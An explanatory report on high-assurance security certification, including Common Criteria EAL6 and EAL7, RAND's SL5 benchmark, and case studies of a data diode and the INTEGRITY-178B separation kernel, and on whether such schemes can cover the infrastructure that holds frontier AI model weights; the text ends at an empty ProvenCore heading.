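# High-assurance security certification and whether it can cover AI infrastructure

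## What certification is and what top-level weight security asks of it

A security certificate is a formal statement, from a body that buyers recognise, that a named version of a product met stated requirements. Most certificates rest on modest evidence. High-assurance certification is a small, more demanding part of the field, in which evaluators assume an attacker with the skill and money of a state. They read the maker's design documents and source code and try to break the product. For a very few products, they also expect a mathematical proof that the design does what it should. Governments built these schemes for equipment that guards their own secrets, such as encryption devices and the gateways between classified and unclassified networks. The computers that train and run the most advanced AI models now hold files that foreign governments may want as much as those secrets, but the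 schemes' authors did not have such computers in mind.

### What there is to steal, and who would try

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The file is therefore the product of everything the developer spent on computing time, data and engineering. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. Someone who steals the file avoids the training costs but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fill. The structure of the weights may reveal that architecture. Once the thief can run the model, nobody monitors or restricts what it does, and the developer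 cannot recall the copy.

States have reasons to want a model's weights beyond saving the cost of training. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee to imagine a company announcing a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for the highest level of protection, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) mainly consider a laboratory that is close to automating its own AI research. They argue that at that stage a model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company, and that rival states have strong incentives to acquire the model or keep others from having it.

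Few thefts are publicly known relative to the level of concern. RAND counted one leading model, arguably two, that had permanently leaked by early 2024. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* lists a 2023 compromise of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and the 2024 charges against a former Google employee over AI trade secrets. None of these is a known case of a state taking frontier weights. But this is weak evidence that no state has done so, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public.

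RAND sorted attackers into five classes and defined a security level against each. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is defined against the handful of operations that the most capable states put first. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an operation as about 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who work on it for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and use state infrastructure and access built over decades. These figures come from the 2024 definition, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints in full. Under that definition, the attacker also has legal cover and can intercept communications infrastructure. An operation one class down has 100 people, a year and $10 million, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred of these annually.

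The goal of SL5 is stated cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" such operations, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the study's lead author, finds no existing facility or security plan that can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against this class of attacker. The experts behind the levels disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

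An attacker of this size will know of software flaws that no one else has found. RAND's answer is to have eight independent layers of defence, each of which the security team believes would hold even if all the others failed. How much protection this gives depends heavily on the team's grounds for that belief.

### Function, assurance, certification, accreditation

A network encryptor is a useful example because it does one job. A company with two buildings puts one box in each. The first scrambles everything that leaves and the second unscrambles it, so a spy on the cable between them can't read the traffic. The box also rejects firmware without the maker's signature and wipes its keys if somebody opens the case. These features, which a data sheet lists, are its security functions.

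Suppose an encryptor has a faulty random-number generator that draws every key from a pool of a few million. Its traffic still looks like noise, it still works with the encryptor at the other end, and it still has every feature on its data sheet. But an attacker who knows about the flaw can try all the keys and read everything. Such a flaw can also be deliberate. RAND includes deliberate backdoors in products among its 38 methods of attack, and the Swiss firm Crypto AG sold cipher machines to governments for decades while the CIA secretly owned it. Assurance is whatever gives a buyer grounds to think that an encryptor has no such flaw. It may be a design document precise enough to check, a review of the source code, a record of who handled the device between factory and delivery, or a report from skilled people who spent months trying to break in. Extra assurance adds no features, so two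 encryptors with identical data sheets can differ enormously in how much anyone knows about them.

Certification turns some of that evidence into a public statement. A laboratory examines a product, say the Model 200 running firmware 4.2, and a recognised body accepts the findings and issues a certificate. The certificate covers only that version, configured as the manual prescribes, against the attacks named in the requirements. If the requirements assume that the device is in a locked room, the certificate gives no assurance against someone who can physically tamper with it. If the maker releases firmware 4.3 a month later to fix a vulnerability, customers must either keep the vulnerable version or install an update that the certificate doesn't cover.

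An official must still decide whether a particular site may operate. This decision is called accreditation, though US agencies often call it authorization. The official considers the encryptor together with the staff who load its keys, the guards at the door and any cable that might bypass it, then accepts the remaining risk. A building full of certified devices can fail because a contractor left an unencrypted line in the basement. An official can also accept an uncertified device if other protections make up for it.

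### The layers of an AI cluster

An AI cluster is thousands of machines working together, and each of its layers either handles the weights or controls something that does. The accelerator chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does the arithmetic and holds weights in its memory. Firmware, the low-level code on the chip and its circuit board, starts and controls the hardware. The operating system sends work to the accelerator through software called a driver. The accelerators sit in a host system, an ordinary server with its own processor, operating system and often a hypervisor, which divides one machine into several isolated ones. Network cards and switches carry data between accelerators, because a frontier model does not fit on one. A scheduler assigns jobs to machines, and machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch turn researchers' code into instructions for the chip.

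The amount of code is the first obstacle to certifying AI infrastructure like an encryptor. Leading laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to Nevo. RAND expected the popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so many other packages, and thought securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort.

### What the SL5 benchmark demands as evidence

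For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, which is a list of measures that experts consider the likely minimum. The levels are cumulative, so an SL5 system must also meet the benchmarks for SL1 to SL4. Most of the measures are security functions or organizational rules, such as networks with no outside connection, armed guards, and a cap on how much data may leave in a month. A few concern assurance, which a certification scheme would have to supply.

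Formal verification, the most exacting of them, is a machine-checked proof that a design satisfies a precise specification in every case the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the cases tried. The benchmark requires it for hardware components that are critical to the security of the weights. One is the interface between the protected environment and the outside world. Another is a device that does not exist yet, which RAND modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without releasing them. The new device would hold the weights, answer queries and accept limited fine-tuning, and its hardware would make it unable to output the weights. Requiring proof only for key components keeps the demand reasonable, provided they are few and small. The benchmark leaves open which properties the proof should establish and who confirms that the specification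 is the right one, which matters because even a flawless proof of the wrong property would not protect the weights.

SL4 requires source-code audits of all hardware on the organisation's devices, and validation that the hardware is secure. For a chip, source code would mean the files that describe its circuits, along with its firmware. RAND adds that network cards and GPUs are a particularly large gap. In an AI cluster, that gap covers nearly the whole machine, since the weights sit in the GPUs and travel through the network cards. An AI developer cannot close the gap alone, because the source code belongs to the chip makers.

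Where nobody can inspect the product, the benchmark relies on the supplier's reputation. Any hardware from outside must have continuous vetting and a recommendation from highly reliable and well-informed sources, for example a short list of trusted providers from the national security community. Software must come from inside the organisation or from a source of similar standing. This gives some assurance, and intelligence agencies may well know things about a supplier that no laboratory could find in its product. But the assurance is about the company, and a trustworthy company can still ship a bad driver. The list does not seem to exist yet, as Nevo proposes that the government consider developing one.

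The benchmark also includes protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the US category for intelligence material that people with top-secret clearance need separate approval to see. RAND points to the government's specifications for building secure rooms and advises developers to consult the relevant agencies about the rest, but says government accreditation is not necessary. Someone still has to judge whether the protection is equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues give the role of accreditation authority to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. This is practical, but it leaves the decision to an employee of the company that pays for the delay if accreditation is refused. Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a compromise, and that heavy spending on security puts a company at a disadvantage if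 its rivals do not spend as much.

The lower levels also adopt measures from certification schemes without the assessments that go with them. SL4 calls for the controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest tier of the US government's programme for cloud services, but doesn't require FedRAMP certification. SL3 borrows from the Pentagon's certification model for contractors but explicitly leaves out its assessment process. The omission is deliberate, since RAND offers the benchmarks as a guide for security teams and describes them as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A government or an insurer that wanted to rely on a claim of SL5 would therefore have a list of measures but nobody to confirm that they were in place.

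### A security level that does not exist

The benchmark does name a grade in one place, where it states that the tamperproof casing of the proposed weight-holding device should conform to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6". FIPS 140-3 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data and protect keys. NIST, the US standards institute that publishes it, describes only four levels. The international equivalent also stops at four, according to the scope of BSI's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection. Security requirements for cryptographic modules*.

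Level 6 may be a mistake for Level 4, or RAND may have wanted something stronger than the scale offers. Either way, no developer can order a casing to that level and no laboratory can test one. RAND partly acknowledges the problem in the next sentence, warning that conformity may not be enough and recommending guidance from national security agencies. The larger problem is that even Level 4 applies only to a module that performs cryptography, while the benchmark calls for a working AI model inside the casing. Thiergart and colleagues use the standard for its usual purpose, asking for at least Level 3 for the encryptors on links between sites.

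Official bodies have begun to say that high-security AI data centres lack a technical standard. NIST announced a workshop for July 2026 on securing AI data centres, noting that America's AI Action Plan, a federal policy document, calls for new technical standards for high-security sites. In the same month, NIST staff members Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, that looks for security gaps by comparing AI data centres with older supercomputing sites. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) had already described frontier training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure, with states and sophisticated insiders among the expected attackers.

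Any new standard will also conflict with the benchmark's deadline for security updates. From SL3 upwards, production systems must install critical updates within seven days, including updates to firmware and to microcode, the instructions inside a processor that its maker can revise after sale. The deadline is sound because attackers study each published fix to find machines that lack it. But a certificate covers only one version, and an SL5 operator may have to replace that version within a week.

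Three government regimes come closest to the assurance that SL5 requires. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating IT products, and its strictest levels are EAL6 and EAL7. The US National Security Agency approves encryption equipment for classified information. American laboratories test cross-domain solutions, the devices that connect networks of different classification. GPUs, their firmware and drivers, and the software that runs clusters change every few weeks or months. Could any of the three regimes evaluate these components, and finish while the tested version is still in use?

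## Common Criteria evaluation at EAL6 and EAL7

Common Criteria can apply to a chip, an operating system or a complete appliance. It grades the evidence for a product's security claims on seven Evaluation Assurance Levels (EALs), with each higher level requiring more evidence and harder testing. In Common Criteria (2022), the edition of the standard now in use, EAL6 is for "protecting high value assets against significant risks" and EAL7 is for extremely high-risk situations. Protecting the weights of a frontier model fits both descriptions. Most new evaluations have had to use this edition since mid-2024, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2024) by atsec, a testing laboratory. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), a newer edition of the part of the standard that defines the levels, keeps all seven.

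### From security target to certificate

An evaluation starts from the security target, a document the developer writes. It names the target of evaluation (TOE), meaning the exact part and version of the product under test, and the EAL the developer is aiming for. It also lists the threats the product counters, the functions that counter them, and assumptions about the product's surroundings. The developer can take much of this content from a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product.

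The laboratory evaluates the security target as well as the product, but the developer decides what to claim. A security target for a GPU could cover the separation of two users' data in memory and leave out firmware updates. The certificate would be accurate but useless to a buyer worried about malicious firmware. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), a draft revision of the standard's first part, warns that irrelevant security properties or unsuitable products "can result in meaningless evaluation results".

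A recent Dutch case shows the remaining steps. *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* (Brown, 2026) describes the EAL4 evaluation of a hypervisor that NVIDIA makes for cars. NVIDIA both developed the product and sponsored its evaluation, which is common in a system where developers pay the laboratories. The developer then supplies evidence: design documents, source code, manuals, test records, and a description of how it controls changes to the code.

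The laboratory was SGS Brightsight in Delft, a commercial firm licensed by the certification body, TrustCB. Evaluators follow Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), a 471-page manual that breaks every requirement into small work units. Its verbs have fixed meanings. "Check" means to make a simple comparison that needs no expertise, and "examine" means to analyse something as an expert. When evaluators find a problem or need an explanation, they write an observation report. In the NVIDIA case, they repeated the developer's complete test plan and added a few tests of their own. They then spent three weeks trying to break in, with a week each on badly formed input, hidden functions and weak checks on where data came from, and found no exploitable vulnerability.

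Evaluators also examine the developer's sites, because someone who can alter the source code there does not need to attack the finished product. Brightsight wrote audit reports on three NVIDIA sites, two in Santa Clara and one in Reno. At EAL4 a developer has to describe the security measures that protect its development work, and at EAL6 and EAL7 it must also justify that they are sufficient.

The laboratory puts its verdicts and reasons into an evaluation technical report for the certification body. TrustCB, which runs the Dutch scheme in cooperation with the interior ministry, approved version 4.0 of the NVIDIA report a day after the date on it, presumably having commented on earlier versions. The technical report is confidential because it contains proprietary information, so buyers depend on TrustCB's reading of it and on an 11-page public report. The public report's passage on threats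 that the product itself does not counter contains a leftover template instruction about when to keep the preceding sentence, so readers can't be sure that the sentence belongs there.

Certificates commonly last five years, but Brown advises customers to set their own date for reassessment because attack methods improve. Evidence can become outdated even during an evaluation. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days or more have passed between the laboratory's search and the end of the certification body's review. The standard does not cover accreditation, for which ISO/IEC treats an evaluation as only one input.

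### What the levels require

Every requirement has a code. The first three letters give the class: ADV for development (design documents and source code), ALC for the product's life cycle, ATE for tests and AVA for vulnerability assessment. The next three letters give the topic and the number gives the grade, so ADV_FSP.5 is the fifth grade of functional specification. The table below follows the packages in Common Criteria. In it, "security functionality" means the parts of the product that must work for its security claims to hold.

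| Topic | EAL4 | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of interfaces (ADV_FSP) | Complete (FSP.4) | Complete and semiformal, with every error message (FSP.5) | As EAL6, plus a formal specification (FSP.6) |
| Internal design (ADV_TDS) | Description of modules (TDS.3) | Complete semiformal description of modules (TDS.5) | As EAL6, plus a formal specification of the larger subsystems (TDS.6) |
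| Source code (ADV_IMP) | Access to all code for the security functionality; a sample matched to the design (IMP.1) | All of that code matched to the design (IMP.2) | Same as EAL6 (IMP.2) |
| Internal structure (ADV_INT) | No requirement | Well structured and not overly complex (INT.3) | Same as EAL6 (INT.3) |
| Formal security model (ADV_SPM) | No requirement | Model with proofs (SPM.1) | Model with proofs, including a proof that links it to the formal interface specification (SPM.1) |
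| Security of development sites (ALC_DVS) | List of measures (DVS.1) | Justification that the measures suffice (DVS.2) | Same as EAL6 (DVS.2) |
| Depth of developer's tests (ATE_DPT) | Down to the basic design (DPT.1) | Down to the modules (DPT.3) | Down to the code or circuits (DPT.4) |
| Evaluators' own tests (ATE_IND) | Sample of the developer's tests, plus some new ones (IND.2) | Same as EAL4 (IND.2) | All of the developer's tests, plus some new ones (IND.3) |
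| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | Resistance to "Enhanced-Basic" attacks (VAN.3) | Resistance to "High" attacks (VAN.5) | Same as EAL6 (VAN.5) |

Evaluators at all three levels can ask a chip maker for the source code that AI developers usually cannot get.

A plus sign after a level means that the developer has added at least one requirement from outside that level's package or raised one to a higher grade. The addition may be minor. NVIDIA's hypervisor is certified at EAL4+ rather than EAL4 because NVIDIA has a basic procedure for handling reported flaws. Another EAL4+ product might have passed AVA_VAN.5, the hardest vulnerability test in the scheme. Buyers have to read the list of additions to know what the plus sign covers.

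The requirement on internal structure is a major difference between EAL6 products and ordinary commercial software. The developer proposes measures of complexity, such as the number of decision points in the code, and must show that all of the security functionality meets them. Unused or redundant code counts against the product. A team can plan for this when starting a small product, but might have to rewrite a large one that is already on sale. Common Criteria describes EAL4 as probably the highest level that a developer could afford to apply to an existing product line.

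### Which parts need a proof

The standard defines three styles of specification. An informal specification uses ordinary language with defined terms. A semiformal one restricts the syntax and fixes the meaning of each expression, as a state diagram or a programming language does. A formal one adds rules of inference, which let its author prove theorems about what it describes.

At EAL6 only the security model has to be formal. The developer builds a mathematical model of the functions claimed in the security target, states the security objectives as properties, and proves that the model has them. For a network encryptor, one property might be that no sequence of events lets unencrypted data leave by the outer port. The interface and design documents remain semiformal. A structured argument, less strict than a proof, connects the interface document to the model. Evaluators rerun the developer's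 proofs with the same tools to confirm that the results are identical, and check that the tools have no known flaws in their logic.

The official texts differ on how much the formal model must cover. The package description for EAL6 refers to a formal model of "select" security policies. Under the Common Criteria methodology, a product fails if its model omits any function claimed in the security target. Each claimed function adds modelling work, so a developer has a reason to claim as few as buyers will accept.

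EAL7 adds formal specifications of the product's external interfaces and of its subsystems, the large blocks of its design. It also adds a proof that the properties of the security model hold for the interface specification, and a proof that the subsystems correctly carry out the behaviour in that specification. The descriptions of the smaller modules inside each subsystem remain semiformal. A proof may be on paper, in which case evaluators check it by hand, so an EAL7 certificate does not guarantee a machine-checked proof.

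No level requires anyone to prove that the source code is correct. At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer must match all the code for the security functionality to the design, but evaluators read only a sample of it closely. For the rest, they may accept that a file belongs to a module because its name and folder make this plausible. The methodology describes a full examination as impractical in almost all cases and unlikely to increase assurance. EAL7 adds tests at the level of the code, but these can miss errors, so an EAL7 product could still contain a programming error that defeats its proven design.

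A buyer who wants proof at the level of code would have to ask for more than the package contains. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2025) makes explicit that a security target can include new assurance requirements that the standard lacks, but someone would still have to work out how to evaluate them. EAL7 already has this problem. The Common Criteria methodology has no general guidance on the formal interface specification or the formal design and refers evaluators to their national authority for instructions, so two countries could reasonably require different things for the same EAL7 label.

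### Scoring an attack

EAL6 and EAL7 use the same vulnerability test, AVA_VAN.5. Evaluators plan a search of all the design evidence in advance, whereas at EAL4 they follow up whatever looks suspicious as they read the design documents. For AVA_VAN.5, they also write down hypotheses, for example that an overlong input could break the separation between two users, then try the attacks that seem possible. When an attack works, they score the effort it took, and this score is called the attack potential.

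Suppose an expert finds that briefly lowering a network encryptor's supply voltage makes it skip the signature check on its firmware. The table shows the range of points for each factor in the methodology and a rating for this invented attack.

| Factor | Lowest and highest score | Attack on the encryptor | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day; 19 for more than six months | Two months | 7 |
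| Expertise | 0 for a layman; 8 for experts in several fields | One expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information; 11 for secrets known to a few individuals | Documents shared under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Access | 0 for unlimited access; 10 for a month or more, or at least 100 samples | Less than a day, with fewer than ten units | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 for standard tools; 9 for several kinds of custom-made equipment | Specialised tools that a laboratory can buy | 4 |
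| Total | 0 to 57 | | 21 |

Scores up to 9 count as Basic, 10 to 13 as Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 as Moderate, 20 to 24 as High, and 25 or more as Beyond High. A product passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every successful attack on it is Beyond High. The voltage attack scores 21, so the encryptor fails. It would pass at EAL5, where the test covers only attacks up to Moderate.

If the attack also needs source code that only certain teams at the maker can see, knowledge scores 7 instead of 3, the total rises to 25, and the encryptor passes with the flaw still in it. If the code later leaks to the public, knowledge scores 0 and the total falls to 18, so the same encryptor would fail even the EAL5 test. Points for secrecy are therefore a poor guide to resistance against intelligence services, which are good at stealing design documents.

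Some of the numbers are more reliable than others. In one of the methodology's examples, a terminal accepts numeric codes and locks after repeated failures. The shortest permitted codes have four digits, with 5,026 possible combinations. An attacker can try 60 an hour, so finding the right one takes about 42 hours on average. Nobody can calculate this way how long an expert will need to find an unknown flaw in firmware. Evaluators often estimate the effort of an attack instead of carrying it out in full, and the methodology states that its point values have no mathematical proof.

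National authorities can adjust the values used to rate attacks on a type of technology. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts access to samples as a separate factor. Before a laboratory could rate attacks on an AI accelerator, its certification body would have to decide which values apply.

Even "High" attack potential falls well short of the SL5 adversary's. An attack that takes more than six months and experts in several fields scores 19 + 8 = 27 before adding points for knowledge, access or equipment. That score is already Beyond High, so a product can pass AVA_VAN.5 and still be vulnerable to the attack. RAND's top two classes of operation could both mount such an attack, since even the smaller has 100 people and a year. The scale also doesn't separate the two classes by time or staff,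 because seven months and seven years both score 19, and a handful of specialists in different fields score the same 8 points as several hundred.

Evaluators are not required to search for attacks of this size. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security notes that Common Criteria does not expect them to test vulnerabilities that need more than the claimed attack potential. A pass at AVA_VAN.5 is still useful evidence that skilled people looked for less demanding attacks and found none that worked. Such attacks are available to criminals and to every state.

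AI clusters are also hard to certify because they combine products from many makers. Common Criteria can certify a combination of separately evaluated products, but the hardest vulnerability test in that procedure covers attacks only up to Enhanced-Basic. Two products that each passed AVA_VAN.5 could therefore form a combination that nobody has tested against an attack rated above 13 points. The alternative, composite evaluation, suits products built in layers, such as an operating system on a certified chip. Evaluators of the upper layer use the results from the layer below and check that the software follows the chip's security instructions. ISO/IEC allows them to repeat this for each added layer. Evaluating a GPU driver this way would require a certified GPU and a chip maker willing to share evaluation results that are normally confidential.

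### How long it takes and what it costs

Public figures on duration and cost are scarce. *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a lecture by Young at the University of Texas at Austin, gives four to six months and $100,000 to $170,000 for EAL2, and one to two years and $300,000 to $750,000 for EAL4. The lecture is undated but describes an international recognition rule that changed in September 2014, so the figures are probably more than 12 years old. The costs seem to be for testing, and Young does not separate the developer's preparation from the laboratory's time.

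Brown's report for the Dutch scheme records three weeks of penetration testing for NVIDIA's EAL4+ hypervisor in 2026. This was a small part of the laboratory's work, which also included reviewing documents, repeating tests and auditing sites. The report does not give the evaluation's price or starting date.

Neither the standard nor the statistics on the official Common Criteria portal give a price or duration for EAL6 or EAL7, and Young's figures stop at EAL4. Preparation probably makes up a larger share of the total at these levels, because the developer has to simplify the code, match all of it to the design and construct the proofs. Young warns that nobody can reverse-engineer the formal model from finished code, so this work has to start with the design. Late preparation can also delay the laboratory. At EAL4, a developer may wait for evaluators to choose a sample of code before matching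 it to the design, but the evaluation then stops until the matching is done.

If EAL6 takes at least as long as Young's estimate for EAL4, a driver released monthly would go through 12 to 24 versions during one evaluation. Better figures for the top levels could show a longer delay, but are unlikely to show one as short as a month.

### How many products have passed

Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* showed 1,794 products with current certificates in July 2025.

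| Level | Without additions | With additions (+) |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 16 | 5 |
| EAL2 | 94 | 159 |
| EAL3 | 19 | 78 |
| EAL4 | 13 | 370 |
| EAL5 | 9 | 337 |
| EAL6 | 2 | 166 |
| EAL7 | 3 | 2 |

The remaining 521 had no EAL, mostly because laboratories tested them against a protection profile instead. Just under a tenth of the products, 173, were at EAL6 or above, and five of those were at EAL7. Certification bodies in three countries issued all 173 certificates: 72 in France, 57 in Germany and 44 in the Netherlands.

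These counts are approximate and change constantly. The portal relies on each certification body to submit its own products, according to jtsec's *2024 CC Statistics Report*. Certificates also expire. sec-certs, a website that collects certification records, shows that an EAL6+ certificate for an NXP smart-card chip lapsed in June 2026, five years after it was issued.

Chips and smart cards are by far the largest category in the official statistics, with 708 of the 1,794, but the statistics do not break the levels down by type of product. The EAL6+ entries on sec-certs include security chips from Infineon. At EAL7+, Common Criteria's *Certified Products* (2024) lists a data diode, a device that lets data through in one direction only. All of these have a narrow job, which agrees with the standard's statement that EAL7 is practical only for products whose security functions are tightly focused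 and suited to extensive formal analysis. A data diode has one rule to enforce, whereas a GPU driver must manage memory, schedule work and accept commands from many programs.

### Recognition abroad

Countries do not always recognise each other's certificates at their full level. Since 2014, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the main international agreement, have recognised evidence only up to EAL2, plus procedures for fixing flaws. The exception is a product that exactly follows a protection profile developed jointly by member countries. Brown also describes SOG-IS, a European agreement whose members recognise certificates up to EAL4 for any product, and above EAL4 only in specific technical domains. A French EAL6 certificate for cluster software outside those domains would therefore count as EAL4 in Germany and EAL2 in the United States.

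Governments have reason to be careful at the top levels, because the evaluators' full report is confidential and each country has to devise its own guidance for the formal parts of EAL7. Young's lecture describes an American policy under which only the NSA tested products at EAL5 and above, and US agencies did not accept foreign certificates at those levels. The United States has since moved from EALs to protection profiles, and none of its 186 certificates in the 2025 count has an EAL.

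An American chip maker that wanted EAL6 for its firmware would probably have to apply in France, Germany or the Netherlands and give a laboratory there access to its source code. The international agreement would not require US agencies to treat the resulting certificate as more than EAL2.

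## Products that reached the top levels

### A data diode with no software

The Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, an EAL7+ product made by Fox Crypto in Delft, is a one-way link between two networks and contains no software. Inside an aluminium case, a photodiode turns light from the sending network into an electrical signal, and a light source turns the signal back into light for the receiving network. The port on the receiving side cannot take input.

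*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) sets out a security policy with two rules: information may flow from the sending side to the receiving side, and it may not flow back. The device has no firmware, programmable logic or memory, so it contains no code. Because the policy has only two rules, the formal model that EAL7 requires can be very short. The security target does not name the tool used for the proofs.

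The certificate holds only if the customer meets three conditions. The diode needs the physical protection that the more sensitive of the two networks requires. Nobody on the receiving network may control the diode's power supply, because switching it on and off would send a signal back to the sender. And nothing else may connect the two networks, apart from more diodes facing the same way. A diode could let training data into a protected AI cluster and stop weights from leaving through it, but a model that answers outside users has to send its answers out, and any link that carries them breaks the third condition.

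The laboratory spent all 10 days of its testing trying to disturb the device physically, according to *Certification Report Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode FFHDD3_1/10* (Ton, 2023). For example, evaluators measured how much of a signal from the receiving network could leak into the power supply.

An earlier model held a Dutch certificate from June 2010 to September 2019, according to sec-certs. The current model passed in July 2018 and again in September 2023. Between those dates, Fox Crypto changed only the documentation, some mechanical parts and some electronics with no security role. Even so, the new certificate came more than eight months after the company sent the laboratory a draft security target. It is unclear how much of the 2018 work the laboratory repeated, because Ton's summary mentions reuse of earlier results but a later passage states that there was none.

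Most network protocols expect a reply, so customers usually need extra software on both sides of a diode. The Fox certificate does not cover that software. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems, which makes another EAL7+ diode, likewise states that its certificate applies to the hardware platform.

### INTEGRITY-178B

Software is harder to certify at these levels. INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system from the American company Green Hills Software, was already running in military fighter planes when the company set up a subsidiary to sell it more widely, according to Dark Reading's *Secure OS Gets Highest NSA Rating, Goes Commercial*. It is a separation kernel, a small operating-system core that divides one computer into partitions that each behave like a separate machine. Programs in different partitions can exchange data only along routes that a system architect has fixed in a configuration file. The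 computer scientist John Rushby proposed the separation kernel in 1981 because larger secure systems had proved so hard to verify.

The evaluated product was one version of this software on one plug-in card with a single PowerPC processor. NIAP, which the NSA manages, runs the US Common Criteria scheme. Its *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) describes a system without a file system, command line, user logins or device drivers. Customers who need a driver can run it inside a partition, outside the evaluated code. NIAP does not say how many lines of code the product has.

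The requirements included a formal model of the security policy. Engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins used the theorem prover ACL2 to show that one partition can affect another only along the permitted routes. Aircraft makers also want this property for safety. Richards (2010), who worked at Rockwell Collins, explains that separation stops faults from spreading between partitions, so functions of different importance can share a computer.

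Green Hills Software's automated tests exercised every instruction and every branch in the code, and the laboratory ran all of the tests. An NSA team then attacked the system with the same kinds of tools as the laboratory and some of its own. The team concluded that the product resists an attacker with "high attack potential", a grade well below the level of attack that SL5 is meant to withstand.

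Programs in separate partitions still share a processor, so one can signal to another through side effects such as how long a task takes. The kernel can close most of these covert channels and slow the rest to any desired rate, though this reduces performance. But the security target also assumes that the programs are trustworthy enough not to exploit them. The risk depends on the size of the secret. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key leaks in about four minutes, while a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. An attacker would therefore want the key that encrypts the weights.

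The evaluation took at least three years. Green Hills Software (2005) announced in August of that year that it was under way, the laboratory finished in April 2008, and NIAP issued its report that September, after the NSA's tests. Some of the delay came from being first. The US protection profile for separation kernels was not final until June 2007, and the evaluators had to develop much of their own method because many of the profile's requirements had no guidance.

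Those special requirements also make the product's label confusing. NIAP's report states that the product does not technically satisfy any EAL and instead meets a grade called "High Robustness". But NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) for a later version lists "EAL 6+, High Robustness", and Green Hills Software's *Security-Critical Overview* still advertises that label.

The later version ran on the same card and processor and was certified almost two and a half years after the first. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011) is more cautious than its predecessor. It warns that customers might have to trust some of the other devices plugged into the same computer, whereas in 2008 NIAP wrote that the card's security did not depend on them. It also notes that the evaluators tested the card with a cache (a fast store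 of recently used data) switched off, partly because programs could use it as a covert channel. Customers would probably want to turn the cache on for speed, which could seriously affect security.

The first certificate had one maintenance update, in July 2009, and the second expired in November 2014, according to sec-certs' *Comparing certificates*.

### Why the NSA retired the profile

The NSA withdrew the separation-kernel profile in 2011, the year of the second certificate. The NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* attributes this to difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" when evaluators applied the profile to complex commodity platforms (ordinary computers on general sale). One of the three documents the agency published to explain the decision dealt with separation kernels on commodity workstations.

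According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the agency still considered separation kernels a sound choice for critical systems and advised developers to keep consulting the profile. But it would no longer support the certification of operating systems in general, and wanted an argument and evidence for each complete system. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues, discusses errata found in the profile after it was published.

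Two suppliers later disagreed in Aviation Today about what the old certificates were worth. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which sells a rival operating system, argued that nobody had maintained them since 2011, so any flaw discovered later remained in the certified versions. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills Software called this technically correct but irrelevant. He said that the public database of vulnerabilities had no entries for the product, and that customers who needed the highest assurance received current evidence at the same standard as the original. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute. The lack of entries is weak evidence, because few outside researchers can obtain an operating system for military aircraft. The current evidence might be excellent, but customers have to judge it without a new certificate.

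The NSA's reasons apply even more strongly to AI clusters. An AI server has far more processors, firmware and drivers than a 2011 workstation, which was already too complex for the profile.

### ProvenCore

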